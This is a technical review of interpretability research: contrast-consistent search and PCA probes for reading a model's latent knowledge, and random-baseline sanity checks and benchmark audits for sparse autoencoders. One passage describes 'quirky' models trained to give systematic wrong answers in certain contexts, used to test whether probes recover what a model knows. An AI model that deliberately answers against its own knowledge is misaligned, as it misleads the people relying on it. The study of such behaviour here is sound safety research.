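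CCS varied least between prompts, but the probe's resistance to misleading text doesn't depend on the logical loss either. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting absurd questions and answers before each real question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% and that of bimodal search rose from 80.0% to 83.4%. Averaged over the five models, neither alternative changed by more than 0.1 points.

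### From logical consistency to contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues knew that PCA worked nearly as well as CCS, and took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in May 2023 what the comparison implied about why CCS works. If a standard method gets 97% or 98% of the accuracy from the same pairs, most of the accuracy probably comes from the pairs, and the logical loss may matter little. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, largely agreed after running their own experiments.

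The comparison supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. All three methods use contrast pairs, so their similar scores are not evidence of what would happen without the pairs. A more drastic ablation, which removes the training, provides better evidence that the pairs matter.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) kept the pairs and the normalisation but left the probe at its random starting values. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%.

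Random directions reach 75% partly because of the scoring rule, which counts a probe that gets 30% of answers right as 70% accurate. But on 400 test questions, the usual number in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the rule would only raise the average score of a direction unrelated to truth from 50% to about 52%. The difference between true and false must therefore also be spread widely through the normalised pairs.

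The result also means that 50% is too low a baseline for the above-chance shares. If random directions had scored 64% in Burns and colleagues' tests, PCA's share of CCS's gain would be (69.2 − 64)/(71.2 − 64), or 72%, compared with 91% from a baseline of 50%. The 64% is only illustrative, though random directions averaged close to that in a later study of other models. A higher baseline reduces the gain from both methods, so the two-point gap between them becomes a larger share of CCS's gain.

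Burns replied that CCS still beat random probes by a wide margin in Roger's experiments, since raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets.

Roger found another sign that accuracy does not depend on logical consistency. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 of being true has a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant answer. On test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this while still classifying accurately. They often broke the rule they were trained to follow by rating both versions of a question as true, or both as false, but the version with the higher probability was usually the right one.

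### The bias term

Replacing the logical loss with PCA also removed the bias b, which CCS learns but PCA and bimodal search lack. The missing bias might account for some of CCS's small lead.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed that the bias has no direct effect on the answers. CCS answers "Yes" when the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5, which is the same as p(x⁺) > p(x⁻). Since the sigmoid always rises, this is equivalent to

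θ · φ̃(x⁺) + b > θ · φ̃(x⁻) + b

and b cancels, leaving

θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

PCA uses this same rule. CCS and PCA therefore differ only in how they choose θ, and the bias can affect accuracy only by changing which θ training produces. Retraining CCS with b fixed at zero would isolate that effect. CCS searches for θ from ten random starting directions and keeps the result with the lowest loss, while PCA has an exact solution.

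### Consistency hidden in the variance

A more serious problem is that PCA on contrast pairs contains a version of the idea it was supposed to replace. EleutherAI, an AI research group, shows this in a write-up of its attempt to improve on CCS. Let X and Y be the scores of the two versions of a question along θ, so that X = θ · φ̃(x⁺) and Y = θ · φ̃(x⁻). Among all directions of the same length, PCA picks the one that maximises

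Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Normalisation has already set the averages of X and Y to zero, so this equals

E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term, including its minus sign, is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore also favours directions along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

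PCA only loosely resembles the logical loss. Suppose that along one direction the two versions of each question score 2 and −2, or −2 and 2. Along a second direction they score 5 and 1, or −5 and −1. The differences are 4 or −4 in both cases, so the variance is 16 and PCA ranks the two directions equally. With a bias of zero, the logical loss averages 0.01 for the first direction and 0.79 for the second, because the second gives both versions of a question the same sign.

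At least two explanations are possible for why PCA does nearly as well as CCS. Consistency may not matter once the pairs exist, or it may matter and PCA may already find a direction that is consistent enough. To distinguish them, an experiment has to vary the weight on consistency while holding fixed the pairs, the normalisation and the way the probe answers questions.

Fry and colleagues came close to this with a loss that has an adjustable setting λ between 0 and 1:

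λ · E[(X + Y)²] − (1 − λ) · E[(X − Y)²]

At λ = 0, minimising this loss is the same as PCA. Near λ = 1, the loss favours directions along which X and Y cancel out, which is a strong form of consistency. Fry and colleagues looked for the value of λ that best reproduced the directions CCS finds, and it was always at least 0.9. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions found with the best λ had an average cosine of 0.63 with those from CCS, compared with 0.78 between different runs of CCS, 0.17 for PCA and 0.02 for random directions.

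So the logical loss changes which direction the probe finds, and PCA approximates that direction poorly. But this change did not improve accuracy overall. The table shows averages over five datasets.

| Activations from | CCS | PCA | Random directions | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
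| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

PCA was 2 points better on average, but each method did much better than the other in some cases. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, CCS scored 52% and PCA 78% with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, CCS scored 98% and PCA 87%. The loss clearly matters in some cases, but someone without labels would have no obvious way to know beforehand whether it would help.

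The probe's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. On BoolQ, CCS gave more confident probabilities with the encoder, where it was barely better than guessing, than with the decoder, where it was almost always right. Fry and colleagues suggest no longer treating its outputs as probabilities. Their loss reached 75.6% when they chose λ for accuracy using labelled training data, so that figure isn't a fair comparison with CCS. PCA has no λ to choose. Fry and colleagues concluded that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS and that several losses can exploit them.

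Different directions can still produce the same answers. Roger trained a series of CCS probes, each restricted to directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, the first probe reached 92% and the second 91%. Farquhar and colleagues compared answers instead of directions and found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They took this as support for Emmons's view, but it is fairly weak support because any two reasonable methods tend to get the easy questions right and fail on the same hard ones.

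### Separate weights for spread and consistency

Experiments by EleutherAI separate the two explanations more directly. EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, separately weights the spread of the scores, Var(X) + Var(Y), and the consistency term, −2Cov(X, Y). Two more terms reward giving paraphrases the same score and separating labelled examples. With equal weights on spread and consistency and no other terms, VINC-S reproduces PCA on pair differences.

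The researchers tested VINC-S on "quirky" models, which were trained to answer truthfully when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears. They trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. They measured performance by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

Averaged over all layers, with one of the two paraphrase styles tested, PCA on pair differences scored 0.611, a simple probe pointing from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.63, and the best settings scored 0.648. Those settings all included the spread term and left out the consistency term. EleutherAI concluded that the consistency term was harmful over all layers and that the spread term was useful. In the earliest layer where the answers were easy to read, almost any setting that included the spread term worked.

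This favours the explanation that consistency is unimportant, at least in the form that PCA uses, but the evidence is limited. EleutherAI calls all the effects small, and some of the best settings also included paraphrases or labels. The probes read activations at a position in the text that the models' additional training had not covered. Even probes trained without the consistency term answered questions by subtracting the score of one version of a contrast pair from the score of the other. EleutherAI reports that this subtraction was often necessary for good performance, which is more direct evidence that the pairs matter than any comparison of losses.

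### When most answers are "Yes"

If contrast pairs and normalisation account for most of CCS's performance, their weaknesses affect both CCS and its simpler replacements. The original comparison did not reveal one of these weaknesses because Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in every dataset.

Suppose that an activation contains a number that is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If half of the correct answers are "Yes", this number averages zero among the "Yes" texts and among the "No" texts, and normalisation leaves it alone. Now suppose that 90% of the correct answers are "Yes". The "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. Subtracting these averages has the following effect:

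| Correct answer | Score of "Yes" text | Score of "No" text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.4 |
| No | −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | −3.6 |

Without normalisation, the differences would have been 2 and −2. For nine questions out of ten, the difference is now 0.4, so a little noise can push it below zero and reverse the answer. The variance of the differences along this direction also falls, from 4 with balanced answers to 1.44, so another feature can more easily have a higher variance than truth. If every correct answer were "Yes", normalisation would remove the truth signal completely.

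On real data, CCS becomes less accurate as the imbalance grows, though by different amounts on different datasets. Ensuring that a dataset is balanced requires knowing the answers, but CCS was meant to work without them. The problem would be severe for a question such as whether an AI system's plan is dangerous, if nearly all its plans are safe.

### Other features that satisfy the same logic

The logical loss was also meant to make the probe find truth and not some other property of the text. Average accuracy doesn't measure whether it does, but Farquhar and colleagues tested this directly.

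Farquhar and colleagues first proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties. If h is any such property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, a probe can give p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss while ignoring truth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it, so experiments are needed to determine which feature CCS finds in practice.

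In one experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probe was supposed to detect whether the review was positive. With the Chinchilla language model, its accuracy at this fell to 50% for CCS, PCA and k-means clustering. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the random word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, also did this, a substantial number of them with 100% accuracy.

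A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the answer at the end of the prompt repeats the word Alice used, rather than represent her opinion as such.

In a third experiment, CCS did worse than PCA and k-means, which don't use the logical loss. The prompts showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, while PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate. The logical loss had not protected against distracting features in the first two experiments either.

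*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the normalisation step. Subtracting the two averages removes the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair, which is the wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Changing the loss does not help if another feature stands out in the pairs.

In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods more widely. They still thought contrast pairs might be useful, and the pairs have worked well when combined with labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which introduced the Alice and Bob models, the best probing method was ordinary logistic regression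 on contrast pairs.

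## Replacing learned parts of sparse autoencoders with random ones

Random probe directions classified statements surprisingly well when contrast pairs were used. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild activations from a learned dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they held parts of SAEs at or near random values during training. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. How much we can conclude from this about trained SAEs depends on which part was random and whether the test uses that part.

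### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features, or properties of its input, than there are numbers in its activations. In this view, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is roughly the sum of the few features present in the input. An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations alone.

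The encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry should be:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and biases, and f is a sparsity rule that sets most of the numbers in z to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

where d_j is the direction of entry j and b_dec is a learned constant. A dictionary entry, with its activation strength z_j and its direction d_j, is called a latent. There are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation.

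In the original design, f is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, so a larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours using the third direction alone because the penalty is lower.

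Newer designs control sparsity through f itself. TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so each activation uses k latents on average, but some use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Researchers compare SAEs at the same L0, the average number of latents active at once.

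If an SAE works as hoped, each decoder direction matches a feature that the network itself uses, and the encoder activates the corresponding latent when that feature is present. Early studies reported latents for many concepts, including DNA sequences and legal terminology. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers evaluate SAEs with proxy measures.

### Four scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

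1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − E[x]‖²]

where E is the average over the data. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

The automated interpretability score measures how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the text sequences that activated a latent most strongly and prompted it for a short description. A second copy of the model, given only the description, predicted which of 100 new sequences would activate the latent. Half of the new sequences activated it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

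Paulo and Belrose (2026) call this version of the score detection in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. Other versions include fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether one highlighted word or word part activates the latent, and simulation, in which it predicts the strength of the activation at each position. Simulation takes more computing power. Paulo and Belrose object that all such scores mix the quality of the description with the quality of the latent. They tested latents without descriptions by asking people and language models to pick which of five text excerpts did not activate the latent. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the 105 latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which suggests that a language model can stand in for a human judge on this task.

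Sparse probing tests whether a few latents encode a known concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. Researchers pick the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, train a probe only on those latents, and measure its accuracy. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

RAVEL tests whether editing SAE latents can change one attribute of an entity in a model's output without changing the others. The SAE encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the result back into an activation, and the model continues from there. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same, so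 an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5.

### Three partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps every direction d_j at its random starting value and trains only the encoder and the biases. The frozen encoder fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

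The main experiments used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with further tests on its layer 19 and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The trained SAEs and the baselines used the same data order and training settings, at five levels of sparsity with L0 ranging from 80 to 320.

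The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Read quickly, this suggests that one random SAE does as well as a trained one on everything. In fact, the figures come from different baselines. The interpretability and editing figures belong to the soft-frozen decoder, though the main text gives its interpretability as 0.88, and the probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder. The full results for BatchTopK on layer 12, at an L0 of 160, are as follows:

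| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing, but with a five-latent probe it reaches only 64% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. The frozen decoder reaches 85% of that accuracy but does much worse on editing. At the higher L0 levels, Korznikov and colleagues report editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder and 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. If an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves between a third and a half of the trained SAE's gain over that score.

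The versions also differ clearly in reconstruction quality. With JumpReLU, the trained SAE explains 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder version 79%, the frozen encoder version 60% and the frozen decoder version 58%. The frozen decoder version therefore leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of drawing the frozen decoder's directions and used the better one, which samples them from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations. These directions already reflect where the activations vary most, so even the frozen decoder was not purely random. Drawing the directions uniformly instead lowered explained variance for BatchTopK from 0.570 to 0.430 and one-latent probing accuracy from 0.692 to 0.669.

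On the other layer and the other model, editing scores were close together for every version, but these results are weak evidence about SAEs. On Gemma's layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so even the trained SAE barely beat an edit that does nothing. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU SAE seems to have collapsed during training, since its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5. This useless SAE still scored 0.485 on editing, close to the trained version's 0.527, so the comparison can't show whether training matters.

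The probing results also vary considerably between datasets and runs. A revised version of the paper marks which differences on Llama are statistically significant. The frozen decoder's drop from 0.874 to 0.771 on five-latent probing is not marked, but a ten-point gap is little evidence that the frozen decoder performs equally well.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

Two of the three headline figures depend on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random its directions really are. A minimum cosine of 0.8 sounds strict, but it leaves a lot of room. Let r be the random starting direction and t a feature direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent's direction to

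w = 0.8r + 0.6t

The squared length of w is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine with r is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with t is 0.6. The direction has turned 37 degrees towards the feature.

For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.09 with a given feature. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore get much closer to a feature than random directions would.

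Several latents can also combine to explain more of the variation along t than one can. A single direction with a cosine of 0.6 to t can explain 0.6², or 36%, of that variation. Suppose five latents start from directions at right angles to each other and to t, and training turns each one as far towards t as allowed, to a cosine of 0.6. Their sum is 3t plus 0.8 times each of the five starting directions, so its squared length is 9 + 5 × 0.64 = 12.2. The sum explains 9/12.2, or 74%, of the variation along t, because the learned parts all point along t while the random parts point in different directions.

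A soft-frozen decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned component of 0.6, which is not a small adjustment. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the decoder must owe its performance to "vanishingly small adjustments" of nearly fixed random directions. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions. This makes a perfect match extremely unlikely, since a decoder direction can equal a feature only if the feature lies that close to the direction's start, but it doesn't limit partial matches in the same way. A minimum cosine of 0.99 would be a much stricter baseline, because it would limit the cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.14.

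This freedom improves reconstruction. When both versions start from uniformly random directions, explained variance for BatchTopK is 0.430 if the decoder can't move, 0.785 if it can move within the constraint and 0.852 if it can move freely. The soft-frozen version therefore achieves about 84% of the gain in explained variance that comes from training the decoder freely. The percentage is the same for JumpReLU.

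Better evidence for the view that SAEs learn little about directions comes from tracking an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starts. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and most directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training. An SAE can achieve good reconstruction before its directions change much, which is a reason not to treat explained variance as evidence that it has found the network's features. This doesn't show that the remaining 95% of training changes nothing important.

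### Scores that never use the decoder

The frozen decoder has another weakness as a test of interpretability scores. The automated interpretability score and sparse probing use only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, so they don't use the decoder's directions after training. In both decoder baselines the encoder trains without restriction, and it can learn to detect recognisable concepts even when the corresponding decoder directions are arbitrary.

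Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this on a trained SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection released by Google DeepMind. He shuffled the decoder so that each latent received another latent's direction, and left the encoder alone. He also built a fully random SAE with the same number of active latents. Three of the six benchmarks he ran on these SAEs correspond to those of Korznikov and colleagues:

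| Version | Probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made the SAE useless for editing but changed its probing and interpretability scores by no more than the evaluation's noise. An SAE whose directions are all wrong can therefore score well on interpretability, which supports the warning that high scores do not prove that the learned directions are right. A frozen decoder's good score on these two tests is also no evidence against a trained SAE's directions, since the tests would give the same result whatever the directions were.

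Freezing the encoder is the more relevant ablation for these scores, and it lowers them more. Only about 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder version of BatchTopK had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. In one-latent probing, the frozen encoder kept 62% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for random weights. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

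The fully random SAE in Chanin's test supports this, as it scored 0.744 on probing and 0.694 on interpretability without learning anything. A baseline of 0.5 is therefore too low here, as it was for contrast-consistent search. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.723 on five-latent probing appears no better than the fully random SAE's probing score, but this is only a rough comparison because Chanin used fewer datasets.

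The fully random SAE also scored well below the trained one on all six benchmarks. The encoder and decoder may therefore partly substitute for each other, because when researchers freeze one, the other adapts to it during training. Measuring this interaction would require testing all four combinations of random and trained parts under the same conditions, but the two papers used different SAEs and settings.

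### Features that are known in advance

Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the true features were known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and generated each artificial activation by adding up a random selection of them, 20 on average, with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the ideal settings for this data. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

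When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In a second version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. BatchTopK then recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), with 71% of the variance explained. TopK recovered 43%. All the designs found the most frequent features and missed the rare ones.

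The result for BatchTopK and JumpReLU is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong dictionary. Unlike the results for the frozen baselines, it doesn't depend on any disputed score. But the failure can't be a general property of SAEs. BatchTopK and TopK differ only in whether the limit on active latents applies to a batch or to each activation. When features were equally frequent, switching from BatchTopK to TopK raised the number recovered from 3 to nearly all 3,200, so the data clearly contained enough information to find them.

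Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the simplicity of the artificial data, noting that on real activations, frozen versions of TopK are again competitive with the trained one. This is a weak reason because it relies on the same scores whose ability to detect learned features is in question. TopK's advantage also held on SynthSAEBench, a more realistic artificial dataset in which features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.644 for TopK and 0.322 for BatchTopK.

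The experiment's features occur independently, which real ones probably do not. This may make the test easier, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations would be unlikely to help designs that already fail without them. The experiment also packs 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, so each overlaps with many others, which may make the test harder. They chose this ratio of 32 features per dimension to match common practice.

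The conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* became narrower between versions. The February 2026 abstract says the results suggest that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract listed for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 specifies that three of four designs failed on the artificial data, and concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues had already written in the earlier version that their baselines were "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They want researchers who propose a new SAE to train all three baselines alongside it and examine the gap between them on each metric separately.

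The evidence supports only the narrower claim, since a trained SAE may still have found the network's own features.

### An audit of the benchmarks

Chanin tested the shuffled decoder as a small part of an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He ran each test five times on the same trained SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is unlikely to be noise. For one-latent probing the threshold is 0.035, so the headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is too small to distinguish from noise. For five-latent probing the threshold is 0.012. The soft-frozen decoder's drop on that test was ten times the threshold and the frozen decoder's was four times, so this less noisy test does distinguish the baselines from the trained SAE.

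The threshold for automated interpretability is 0.016 with 1,000 latents per run. Korznikov and colleagues used only 200, which makes their averages noisier, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 or 0.88 is hard to judge. These thresholds cover only the noise from evaluating one SAE, and training a second SAE from another seed adds more noise.

Chanin also checked whether scores rise as an SAE trains and found that two of them often fall. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned a shortcut, such as using gender to guess a person's profession, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important to one concept and tests whether probes for related concepts still work. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores declined during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is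 better than a trained one.

For a third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He also built an SAE with exactly the right directions and activations. At the standard setting, this perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

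Sparse probing did much better. On tasks that combined several features, its accuracy with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the match between learned and true directions. Sparse probing never uses the decoder, but in ordinary training the encoder and decoder develop together, so an SAE that detects the right features usually has good directions for them too. Freezing or shuffling the decoder breaks that link. Sparse probing can therefore be a reasonable guide for comparing normally trained SAEs but still fail to reveal that an SAE's directions have been randomised.

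Even so, its scores reach a ceiling. With 16 latents and tasks based on single features, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable benchmark in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. It derives from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan, which compared SAEs with simpler tools. When Chanin trained four closely related SAE variants with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction.

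Randomising the language model, rather than parts of the SAE, raises a similar worry about the scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar interpretability scores whether the language model's weights are trained or random.

### Tests that do separate learned from random dictionaries

Later studies have used random dictionaries as a standard control, with results that depend on the test. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of models that summarise satellite images. On one of these models, AlphaEarth, 88% of the SAE's latents matched at most one of 20 groups of geographic concepts, such as water or cropland, while the raw numbers in the model's output matched a median of 12 groups each. An SAE with a frozen random decoder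 showed the same pattern, so Benson and colleagues credit sparsity, not the learned dictionary, for what would usually count as a success for the SAE. The learned dictionary did greatly improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random one.

Learned latents have a clearer advantage in a search task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to find matching items, for example in formal mathematics, and compares a trained SAE with a random encoder that has the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The criterion for success, set before the test, was at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The random encoder had no trained parts, so it is an easier baseline to beat than the frozen decoder.

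Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether two SAEs trained from different random seeds contain latents that do the same thing. The SAEs read a middle or late layer of an image model. Li paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose direction was most similar, using each latent at most once. Li then subtracted one latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model, and repeated this with its partner. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

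Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the image model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents.

The zero for random decoders is less impressive than it looks. Applied at the layer where the edit takes place, Li's measure of disagreement is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the latents' activations agree across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible choice of r gives 1 − (cρ)², which is at most a quarter only if cρ is at least 0.87. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions has almost no chance of being that close to a learned one, whatever its encoder has learned. The same reasoning suggests that soft-frozen SAEs would do badly. Two latents that start at right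 angles to each other and both lean as far as possible towards the same perpendicular feature have a cosine of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The test is still useful because, unlike the interpretability score, it requires the encoder and decoder to agree with those of an independently trained SAE. By that standard, the trained SAEs had learned something reproducible, but at least 30% of the pairs failed in every setting, and 88% failed in the worst one. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case in which the reconstruction of SAEs trained with little compute could appear to have converged, even though the similarity between directions from different seeds was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

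## Leaving sparse autoencoders out of probing, steering and circuit tracing

Researchers have tested whether probing, steering and circuit tracing need a dictionary at all by removing the SAE and running the remaining steps on the network's raw activations or neurons. Circuit tracing means finding the small set of units inside a network that produce a particular behaviour. Replacing the SAE with a random dictionary instead tests whether the SAE's training matters.

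### Probing with and without latents

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. But they could make a concept easier to learn. If one latent is active almost only on mentions of basketball, a probe needs few examples to find it, whereas a probe on raw activations has to learn a direction in thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this advantage to appear when training data were scarce or flawed.

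They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text. They trained ordinary probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and trained sparse SAE probes with logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents.

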